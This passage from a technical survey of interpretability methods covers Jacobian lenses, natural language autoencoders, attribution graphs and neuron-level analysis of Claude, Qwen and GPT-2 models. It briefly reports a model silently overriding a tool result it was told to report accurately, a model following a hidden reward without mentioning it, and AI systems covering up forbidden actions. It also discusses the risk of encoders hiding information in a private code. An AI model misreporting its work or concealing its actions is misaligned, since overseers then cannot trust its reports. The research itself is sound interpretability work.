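where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The two numbers in $c$, the lens coordinates, are the amounts of $v_s$ and $v_t$ that together come closest to reproducing $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps them. If an activation contained 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the edit would take away 2.5 units of the spider vector and add 2.5 of the ant vector. Everything at right angles to both stays as it was.

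When they made this swap at every position in the prompt, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant. A memorised link between web-spinning and the number 8 wouldn't produce that change.

Swapping in the "ant" vector might change the answer only because that vector contains a little of "6", since "ant" and "6" occur together in text. If so, swapping the answers directly should start to work at about the same depth. Gurnee and colleagues compared the two swaps on a set of such prompts in Sonnet 4.5 and found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent. This fits a model that first finds the animal and then looks up its number of legs.

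### Three numbers in order

The arithmetic prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" has two intermediate values, 21 and 42. Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49 without writing any working. Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 by percentage of the network's depth. In the first third, none of the three numbers appears in the readout. All three then rise in the ranking together and separate from about layer 71. The值 21 reaches the top first, 42 follows roughly eight layers later, and 49 gets there only in the last few layers. In patching experiments, the values affected the answer at the same depths. Nanda points out that these experiments didn't depend on the lens, because each number's direction was estimated from average differences between activations.

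Behavioural tests could not have shown which procedure the model uses, because multiplying out the brackets, $4 \times 2 + 17 \times 2 + 7$, also gives the right answer every time. That procedure goes through 8 and 34 and does not need 21. Seeing 21 at the top of the list before 42 is therefore evidence that the model added 4 and 17 first, at least on this prompt.

### How often the swaps work

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the spider test on 50 two-step factual prompts, choosing the replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate. They counted a swap as successful only when the model's top prediction became the answer that fit the replacement. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

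These rates are high, since the replacement answer would almost never come out on top by chance. The failures are harder to interpret, because the model may have had a second route to the answer or the lens vector may have been a poor match for the model's own representation. Another experiment gives some reason to suspect a poor match. The researchers made swaps such as France for China in prompts that asked for different things (the capital, the language, the continent) and got the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly present in the readout. Swaps worked reliably for countries but poorly for number words. A researcher can therefore check how strongly a concept registers before relying on a swap, and a failed swap is weak evidence that the model didn't use the concept.

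A further test, on 90 two-step prompts, compared the lens with an ordinary probe. For each unspoken intermediate, such as China, the researchers collected prompts that imply it through different clues and ask different questions about it. They averaged the activations over these prompts and subtracted the average over all the intermediates, which gave a direction for "China" computed without the lens. They split this direction into the best approximation they could build by adding together 25 lens vectors, which accounted for only 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. They then ran the swap with each part.

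| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The lens vectors themselves | 60% |
| The lens-aligned part of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens coordinates held fixed | 6% |

In the last row, they held the concept's lens coordinates at their values from an ordinary run, so the swap couldn't reintroduce the new concept through them. The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that most of the remainder's effect comes from later layers working out the concept again and writing it along the lens directions. Most of what this probe picked up therefore had little influence on the answer.

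All these results come from Claude models. Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with mixed results. With the lens, they found English intermediates for prompts written in other languages, and swapping these intermediates changed the answers. They also found the correct spelling of a mistyped word. The arithmetic test failed, as did the poetry test, in which the lens should reveal a rhyme word that the model has planned. Nanda thinks a weaker model or mistakes in the replication could explain both failures.

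On two-step factual prompts, swapping the intermediate step worked to some extent on Qwen, but swapping the answer worked better throughout. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general direction for Frenchness with one for "capital city" and reach Paris without taking France as a separate step. If so, swapping France and swapping Paris should be about equally effective. Unlike the Qwen results, the timing comparison on Sonnet 4.5 is evidence against this explanation. A successful swap from spider to ant on one model therefore does not show whether another model takes two steps. Anyone claiming that it does should compare the intermediate swap with the answer swap on their own model and prompts.

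The Jacobian lens may do worst on small, old models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* reports that it ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, often thousands of places down the list. Ranking the final answer isn't the Jacobian lens's main purpose, but the replication reports that it also did worse on a task where the theory behind it predicts it should do better. Fitting it on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference, and in Gurnee and colleagues' own tests ten prompts did almost as well as a thousand, so the amount of text seems an unlikely cause.

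### What the lens leaves out

Some computations don't go through the lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages in Spanish and other languages, without naming the language, and swapped the language's lens vector for another language's. When they replaced Spanish with French, the model said the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted into the text. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer on the paper, says the model can use the same fact by two routes, and that the swap disrupts only one of them.

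"Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all four tasks, including the two where changing it had no effect. So a word's presence in the readout doesn't show that the model is using it for the task. With the rule "reply only in French", "French" may likewise appear without being used, since changing "Spanish" didn't affect whether the model kept to a language.

A model can also keep track of something that doesn't appear in the readout. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks each line in about the right place, so it must be tracking length somehow. Yet the readout contained no numbers during this task, and a swap that turned every count in the forties into one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the number of characters in a line, the model answered "46", numbers appeared at twenty positions in the readout,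 and the same swap changed the answer to "65". When they asked for only the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". Someone who looked only at the first task might have concluded that the model doesn't count characters.

The model's vocabulary also limits what the lens can show. Each lens vector belongs to one token, so a concept that takes several tokens to write has no vector of its own. Nanda notes that many models split numbers into single digits, so an intermediate value of 22 would have no single token to appear under in those models. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases. The limit is a serious problem for rules, which are seldom one word long. If a model had inferred from three invoices that amounts above $1,000 need a manager's signature, the readout might contain "manager" or "approval", and a person would have to guess the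 rest. Larger vocabularies help a little. Qwen's includes some whole Chinese phrases as single tokens, including a few that seem to mark ambiguous sentences.

In roughly the first third of the network, the lists are mostly noise, either because there is nothing there that the model could put into words or because the lens can't read it. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* favours the second explanation. Computing a Jacobian means working backwards from the last layer, and errors build up on the way. The R-lens reduces them by treating some of the network's nonlinear parts, such as the rescaling factor before each layer, as constants during this backward pass. On a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, it found "Japan" at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens didn't find it until layer 14. The layer 2 result may only reflect an association with the word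 "sushi". But the R-lens directions do seem to affect the model's answers, because on nearly all the models tested, removing the R-lens vectors for the intermediate steps lowered accuracy on two-step questions more than removing the Jacobian lens vectors did. The R-lens did not improve readouts on the smallest models.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, built on this in October with the J++ lens. The original lens gives every position in the training text equal weight, even though some positions contribute very noisy gradients. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combines them with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly remove clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens's backward pass and filters out spurious words. The result is still one matrix per layer, so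 it can replace the original lens without other changes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate values more reliably than either predecessor, but they ask readers to treat their short note as preliminary. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026), from late November, is a guide to the growing number of variants and points to a benchmark called WorkspaceBench for comparing them.

Even with these refinements, the method finds variables and not the algorithm that computes them, which Nanda sees as its basic limit. The readout for the arithmetic prompt contains 21 and then 42, but it doesn't show which attention heads brought 4 and 17 together, or whether the model added them by carrying digits or by combining an estimate with a final digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did for 36+59. Nanda recommends the lens mainly for generating hypotheses, and expects many false positives. He trusts it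 less for interventions than for reading, because any error in a lens vector goes into the model along with the concept. To find the computation, researchers have to trace how the features in one layer affect those in the next.

### Natural language autoencoders

A lens produces a list of words that the reader has to interpret, such as "manager, approval, sign". Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic released in May 2026, produce sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of an ordinary token and writes a few short paragraphs describing it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the original activation, so it can't recover anything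 important that the verbaliser left out.

Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(h)}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here AV is the verbaliser, $z$ is its description of the activation $h$, and AR is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning that gives a higher reward to descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if it reproduces every activation exactly. Untrained copies wrote nonsense, so the team first trained both on summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and the full training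 raised it to 0.6–0.8.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

This formula rewards a description if the reconstructor can recover the right activation from it, whether or not the description is true. When the text was about Korean historical records, one description named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that wasn't in the text. The claim is false, but it points the reconstructor to the right region of activation space. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting single claims and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did the most damage on average, but deleting false claims on a related subject did more damage than deleting unrelated false claims. So training gives the verbaliser some reward for inventing plausible details. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training,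 while the reconstructions improved.

The two copies could also develop a private code that hides information in word choice or paragraph order. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the text.

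A more important problem for tracing rules is that the verbaliser is itself a capable language model. Given an activation that contains "Texas" and "capital city", it could infer "Austin" and include it in the description before the model under study had reached that step. This might not make the reconstruction worse, and the description would then attribute to the model a step it hadn't yet taken. The reconstruction also leaves between a fifth and two fifths of the variance unexplained. The variable of interest may lie in that part, and the experiment with the 90 prompts suggests that a small share of the variance can account for most of the effect on the answer.

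### How to corroborate a description

Researchers can easily check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have nothing to compare with claims about the model's reasoning, which are the interesting ones. The measured error rates cover only claims about the text, but they offer some guidance for reading the rest. General themes were right more often than names and quotations, and claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were right more often than claims that appeared once. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, accordingly advises reading for themes and confirming them by other methods. It adds that the method takes a lot of computation, since the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for every activation.

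One way to check a description of an activation is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description. They ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at that point. When they added it strongly enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

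Pushing a model towards "mouse" may make it say "mouse" whatever it had planned, which weakens this test. A second experiment avoids the problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers edited the description, changing only the reward to a penalty, the model gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random push. The edit didn't name a number for the model to repeat, so it must have changed something that the choice of number depended on.

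Evidence can also come from outside the activations. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker appeared repeatedly in the descriptions. In one case the researchers suspected that the word "vodka" in the prompt was the cause, but the model still answered in Russian when they changed it to "champagne". The descriptions led them to suspect that someone had translated the questions in some training data into English but left the answers in the original language, and they searched for such data and found it.

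In another case, two rules conflicted. A user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, and the system prompt told it to report the tool's results accurately. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. This answer alone doesn't show whether the model rejected 492 after checking it or never took it into account. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and later went back to that value. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then traced the features behind the answer in an attribution graph. A feature for "ends in 91" was active from the original problem onwards. When the model wrote the answer, it drew on both its own result and the tool's, but gave more weight to its own.

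## Tracing the path from input to output as a graph

A lens can show intermediate steps such as 21 and 42, but not how the model got from one to the next. An attribution graph is an attempt to diagram those connections for a single prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely outputs, and each arrow has a number for how much one node contributed to the next.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the current form of the method in *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025). Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper.

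### Replacing neurons with features

MLPs are the main obstacle to tracing features through a transformer. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), an interpretable feature is typically a combination of many neurons. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function, so the effect of one feature on another depends on everything else those neurons receive.

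A transcoder is a second network that learns to imitate an MLP. It takes the same input and tries to produce the same output, but it has far more units than the MLP has neurons, and training pushes it to use only a few of them at a time. These units often turn out to stand for recognisable concepts, so researchers treat them as features. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

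$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ lists the feature activations, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the imitation of the MLP's output $y^\ell$. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises

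$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell, i} \tanh\left(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The first term penalises poor imitation and the second penalises active features. Because tanh levels off, strengthening a feature that is already strongly active adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the penalty works roughly like a count of active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

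### Making the copy exact on one prompt

Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model, but its errors in early layers carry into later ones. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. At every layer and position, they add the difference between the real MLP's output and the transcoder's output as an error term. They also freeze the attention weights and rescaling factors at the values they had when the original model processed the prompt.

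The local replacement model then reproduces the original model's output exactly. This match is guaranteed, so it is not evidence that the features are right. The output would match even if the transcoder had learned nothing, because the error terms would make up the difference.

Holding attention and rescaling constant makes the graph possible, because the input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, each with a definite size.

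### Calculating an arrow

The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(d_s^{\,\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell}\; e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction that the target reads. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a vector travels from the place where $s$ writes it to the place where $t$ reads it, along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. It is a Jacobian like the one in the Jacobian lens, but it belongs to this one prompt instead of an average over many, and it excludes paths through the MLPs because the features already account for those.

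Take a made-up graph for the Dallas prompt with three features, "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin". "Dallas" has an activation of 2 and its weight to "Texas" is 1.5, so the arrow between them is 3. If nothing else feeds "Texas", its activation is also 3. Suppose "Texas" writes the vector $(1, 2)$ and "say Austin" reads along $(0.4, 0.2)$, with nothing altering the vector on the way. The weight is then $1 \times 0.4 + 2 \times 0.2 = 0.8$, and the arrow is $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$. "Say Austin" gets two more inputs:

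| Input to "say Austin" | Calculation | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 3 × 0.8 | 2.4 | 60% |
| "Dallas", directly | 2 × 0.3 | 0.6 | 15% |
| Error terms | | 1.0 | 25% |

The contributions add up to 4.0, which is the activation of "say Austin", provided its threshold is lower than that. In this example, both the two-step route and the shortcut contribute, and the two-step route is four times as strong. The remaining 25% comes from something the transcoder couldn't describe. Researchers can test the graph by removing "Texas", which should reduce the activation of "say Austin" to 1.6.

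"Dallas" has more influence than its direct 15%, because it is also the only source of "Texas". Adding the two paths gives $0.15 + 1.00 \times 0.60 = 0.75$. For a full graph, Ameisen and colleagues put the shares into a matrix $M$, using absolute values because some arrows are negative, and add up paths of every length:

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

The entries of $B$ give the total influence of each node on each other node.

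### From a million arrows to a diagram

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues prune it to the nodes and arrows that most influence the output. Their default settings remove about nine in ten nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the remaining analysis is slow and manual.

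A researcher labels each feature by looking at passages where it is active and at the words it promotes, then groups features with similar roles. For example, when an 18-layer research model smaller than Haiku completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG", three features were active on the word "Digital". They respond to the word in different contexts, but only its first letter mattered here, and the three had the same effect on later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treated them as one unit. They tried several ways to automate the grouping, but none worked in general.

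The final diagram therefore depends on the researcher's judgement, and someone else could draw a different one from the same graph. Lindsey and colleagues limited hindsight bias by finalising their labels and groups before they ran any interventions.

### Adding 36 and 59

Addition is an unusually good test because Ameisen and colleagues could plot each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Each plot fully describes when the feature is active on these sums. For most other tasks, researchers label features from only a sample of text.

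In the graph for 36 + 59, the two pathways split at the start. Some features respond to the final digits, 6 and 9, and others to the approximate size of each number. On the final-digit path, a feature that Ameisen and colleagues call "_6 + _9" is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes a feature for sums ending in 5. On the size path, features for rough values lead to one for sums near 92. Near the output, both paths feed into features for a sum ending in 95.

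The step through "_6 + _9" looks redundant. It would seem simpler for the model to go straight from the two numbers to a general feature for "the sum is 5", but a single feature can't do this. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a weighted sum in which each of the two numbers makes its own separate contribution. Write $f(x, y)$ for the input when the numbers are $x$ and $y$. Then

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

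because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and neither of these is 5. The model needs an intermediate step that recognises particular pairs, much like entries in a memorised addition table.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by flipping the sign of one group of features at a time. Flipping the features for the final digit 6 made the rest of the final-digit path collapse but left the size path mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which is the result of keeping the tens digit and adding 9 to itself, as if the second number's final digit had replaced the missing 6. If that were the explanation, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model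 answered 91. The interventions support the claim that there are two separate paths, but not this explanation of the wrong answers.

Suppressing the size features did not change the final-digit path. The arrows also hold for other sums. Features for numbers ending in 5 get input from "7 + 8" features as well as from "6 + 9" features. So the graph describes a procedure that applies to more than one prompt, and it differs from the carrying procedure that the model describes when asked.

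Labelling features was hard even for addition. Working from ordinary text, Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook the "_6 + _9" feature for one that detects any sum ending in 5, which would also be active for 7 + 8. They found the mistake only because they could plot the feature's activity for every sum. Nobody can make such a plot for features involved in refusing a request, and Ameisen and colleagues expect the labels there to be less reliable.

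### When a known name overrides a refusal

Lindsey and colleagues also found two learned rules that compete. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, then asked the same about "Michael Batkin", a name they had made up. The model answered "basketball" for Jordan and, for Batkin, answered that it couldn't find such a person.

Haiku seems to decline questions by default. A group of "can't answer" features becomes active unless features for familiar people, or for questions the model can answer, suppress it. The two rules are roughly "say that you don't know" and "give the answer if you know it". They conflict on the question about Jordan, and recognising the name settles the conflict. When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the known-answer features on the question about Batkin, the model said that he plays chess.

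The mechanism can go wrong when the model recognises a name but hasn't learned the answer. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues think the familiar name suppressed the "can't answer" features.

An ordinary attribution graph of the question about Jordan would omit the losing rule, because the graph includes only active features and the other rule has suppressed the "can't answer" features. Lindsey and colleagues found these features by comparing the two prompts and keeping every feature that was active on at least one. To trace a conflict, it is better to make the same comparison between two prompts on which different rules win, because a graph of a single prompt may show no sign that the rules competed.

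### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are the successful ones, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the transcoder reproduces the original model by running the full replacement model, without error terms, on varied text and checking how often its top prediction matched the original's. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the predictions matched 50% of the time. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the score on all text would probably be higher. The reconstruction error averaged about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku.

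The errors matter most on unusual inputs. In one case, a user asked Haiku for password-stealing malware in garbled text with random capitals, and the model refused. Almost every node on the garbled words was an error term, which has no incoming arrows, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. A tester may need unusual wording to tell two rules apart, but graphs are least likely to work on such wording.

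Because attention is frozen, the graph also doesn't explain why attention heads attend where they do. It includes only the information they move. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". Its attribution graph leads from the first "Sally" to the second, but omits the interesting step, in which the heads search for whatever followed "Aunt" earlier. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model answers B because something marked option B as correct, but not how the model determined that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs essentially useless in many such cases. This could be a serious limitation for studying conflicting instructions, because the outcome may depend on which instruction the heads attend to.

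Researchers are working to close this gap. For *Tracing Feature Circuits*, a small project on GPT-2, nuppal (2026) trained transcoders for attention as well as for the MLPs. One set of features describes the information sought at a position, and another describes the information available at earlier positions, so a graph can in principle explain a match as pairs of features. Ameisen and colleagues expected this to be difficult because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

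The features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature covered only some of the contexts. Larger transcoders produced narrower features. A general rule could likewise appear in the graphs as dozens of special cases, even if the model represents it as a single rule.

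Finally, the transcoder may compute the same result as the model in a different way. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in layer 1. This makes the graph much easier to read, but if "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other across layers, the graph no longer shows it. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. That is enough for generating hypotheses, but individual arrows can still be wrong.

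### Goodfire's test on a known mechanism

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the method to a mechanism that other researchers had already worked out, whereas with Haiku nobody knows the right answer in advance. The task is for GPT-2 Small, an early and tiny OpenAI model, to complete the second year in "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found MLP neurons that together raise the scores of years later than the first year and lower those of earlier ones.

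Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features. The transcoder matched the model's top token 59% of the time. The researchers built a graph for the 1711 prompt and picked the most influential features. Then they varied the first year and measured which second years each feature promoted.

Many of these features were clearly relevant. In ordinary text, the most influential feature for the output "18" is active just before large years in passages full of dates, including one in Roman numerals. But the rule itself was harder to find. The most influential feature mostly promotes numbers above 60, whatever the first year is, so it would promote 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another feature affects the output only when the first year is 1711. A third promotes small numbers, which is the opposite of what the task requires.

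Some features seemed to belong to other tasks. One promotes even numbers when the first year is odd, and in ordinary text it activates before the second half of contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons". It was the sixth most influential feature for the output "20".

Goodfire concludes that the method found relevant structure without the original study's laborious experiments, but gave a less clear picture. One reason may be that the graph came from a single prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues combined results from many. Another may be that Goodfire's way of measuring each feature's effect doesn't suit transcoders. Someone who had only this graph and didn't already know the answer could easily have reported that GPT-2 tends to predict large numbers or has memorised what follows 1711. Prompts with other first years were needed to show that neither description covers the task.

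### Tracing through the model's own neurons

A transcoder takes a lot of compute to train and introduces errors of its own. Researchers could avoid both problems by building the graph from the model's own neurons, if those neurons were understandable. Most of the field had assumed they weren't, because each neuron seemed to help represent many unrelated concepts.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges part of this assumption. It reports that circuits built from MLP neurons can be as small as those built from sparse autoencoders, which are related to transcoders but break down activations at one point in the network. The paper's pipeline ranks neurons by gradient-based attribution, which in its simplest form multiplies a neuron's activation by the rate at which the answer's score changes with that activation.

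On a standard test of subject–verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are", about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues also traced the route from city to state to capital. They found small groups of neurons for individual steps, including one that maps a city to its state, and steering these groups changed the answer. This is good evidence for the two-step rule, and it doesn't depend on a transcoder.

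Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found that transcoders did better on every measure than neurons with the weak activations removed. This doesn't contradict the result from Arora and colleagues, who compared neurons with a different kind of feature and measured the size of the circuit. A small circuit can still be hard to read, because someone has to work out what each of the hundred neurons responds to.

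In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons are much easier to interpret than people thought. Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations of a neuron as separate "poles", since the two may mean different things. Cammarata estimates that in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

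On this account, much of the apparent mixing arises because what a neuron detects expands during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think it combined unrelated things. In November, Anthropic researchers similarly reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

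The jump from 1.7% to 90% is less dramatic than it looks, because the models, tools and standards all changed. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this objection in *I Can See Everything*, a survey of reactions to the essay. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly sampled GPT-2 XL neurons. That is still a large increase, and it must come from the tools and the standard, since the model is the same.

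It is hard to say how much of this depends on the standard for a single meaning. A famous neuron in an early image model responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of pointed shapes, which counts as a single meaning. Nanda thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed, as IBTimes UK reports in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. A loose definition makes it harder to trace a rule. If a circuit goes through the "do it yourself" neuron, the researcher still has to find out whether the phrase or the letters activated it on that prompt.

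Using neurons doesn't solve the attention problem either, since a neuron's activation can't explain why a head looked at one instruction and not another.

### Is complete tracing a realistic goal?

Cammarata's essay revived the hope that researchers might one day understand a whole network. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball of OpenAI imagines engineers switching off the parts of a model that produce deception and monitoring the rest in real time. He grants that Cammarata may be wrong, and recalls a warning from Chris Olah, a founder of interpretability research, that much of a network may be unobservable, like dark matter. Mowshowitz thinks the essay is an important update but doesn't think it shows that interpretability will soon be solved.

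Nanda doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. According to Hindustan Times, one of his objections is that even if researchers know what a neuron for pointed objects does by itself, it could do something else together with a neuron for socks, and nobody can check every combination.

How serious this is depends on the claim. A researcher can show that Haiku used "Texas" on its way to "Austin" with only the relevant part of the graph and an intervention that confirms it. But showing that a model did *not* consider some other rule requires accounting for everything else that could have affected the answer. If a quarter of the input came from error terms, as in the made-up Dallas graph, such a claim would have little support. Clean neurons would remove the error terms but not the combinations.

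Another option is to train models that are easier to trace. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from OpenAI, describes models in which training forces most weights to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. The researchers prune the model to isolate the part that performs a given task. They hope eventually to produce a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3. They have only preliminary results on using such models to explain ordinary models.

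Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from complete tracing. One is Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which announced in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering. It now works on problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and measures its progress empirically. Nanda's doubts about Goodfire's essay are consistent with that decision, but his argument about combinations has to be judged on its own merits.

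Anthropic's team, which developed attribution graphs, followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had long focused mainly on understanding models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, but over the past year had moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so their text reveals less. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Another reason is the need to investigate why AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted or which parts of the context drove its decision, and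 a partial trace can sometimes show this.

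## Testing a trace by changing the model's internal state

A lens readout or an attribution graph is a hypothesis about what the model did. To test it, a researcher derives a prediction that could turn out false, changes something inside the model and compares the new output with the prediction.

The trace from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" passed one such test in Claude 3.5 Haiku, when replacing the model's internal representation of "Texas" with that of "California" produced "Sacramento". A trace also predicts what should stay the same, such as the model still naming a state capital in this example. Researchers should write down these predictions and those of the rival explanation before the run, because they can explain almost any result afterwards.

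### Removing a component

An ablation shows whether a behaviour depends on a component. The usual versions differ in what the researcher puts in the component's place.

Zero ablation sets an activation to zero. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. If a neuron is normally near 5, setting it to zero may strongly affect later layers. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a dataset, which keeps what the inputs have in common and removes what varies between them. Resampled ablation uses the activation from another input, so the model does produce this value, but it carries information about the other input.

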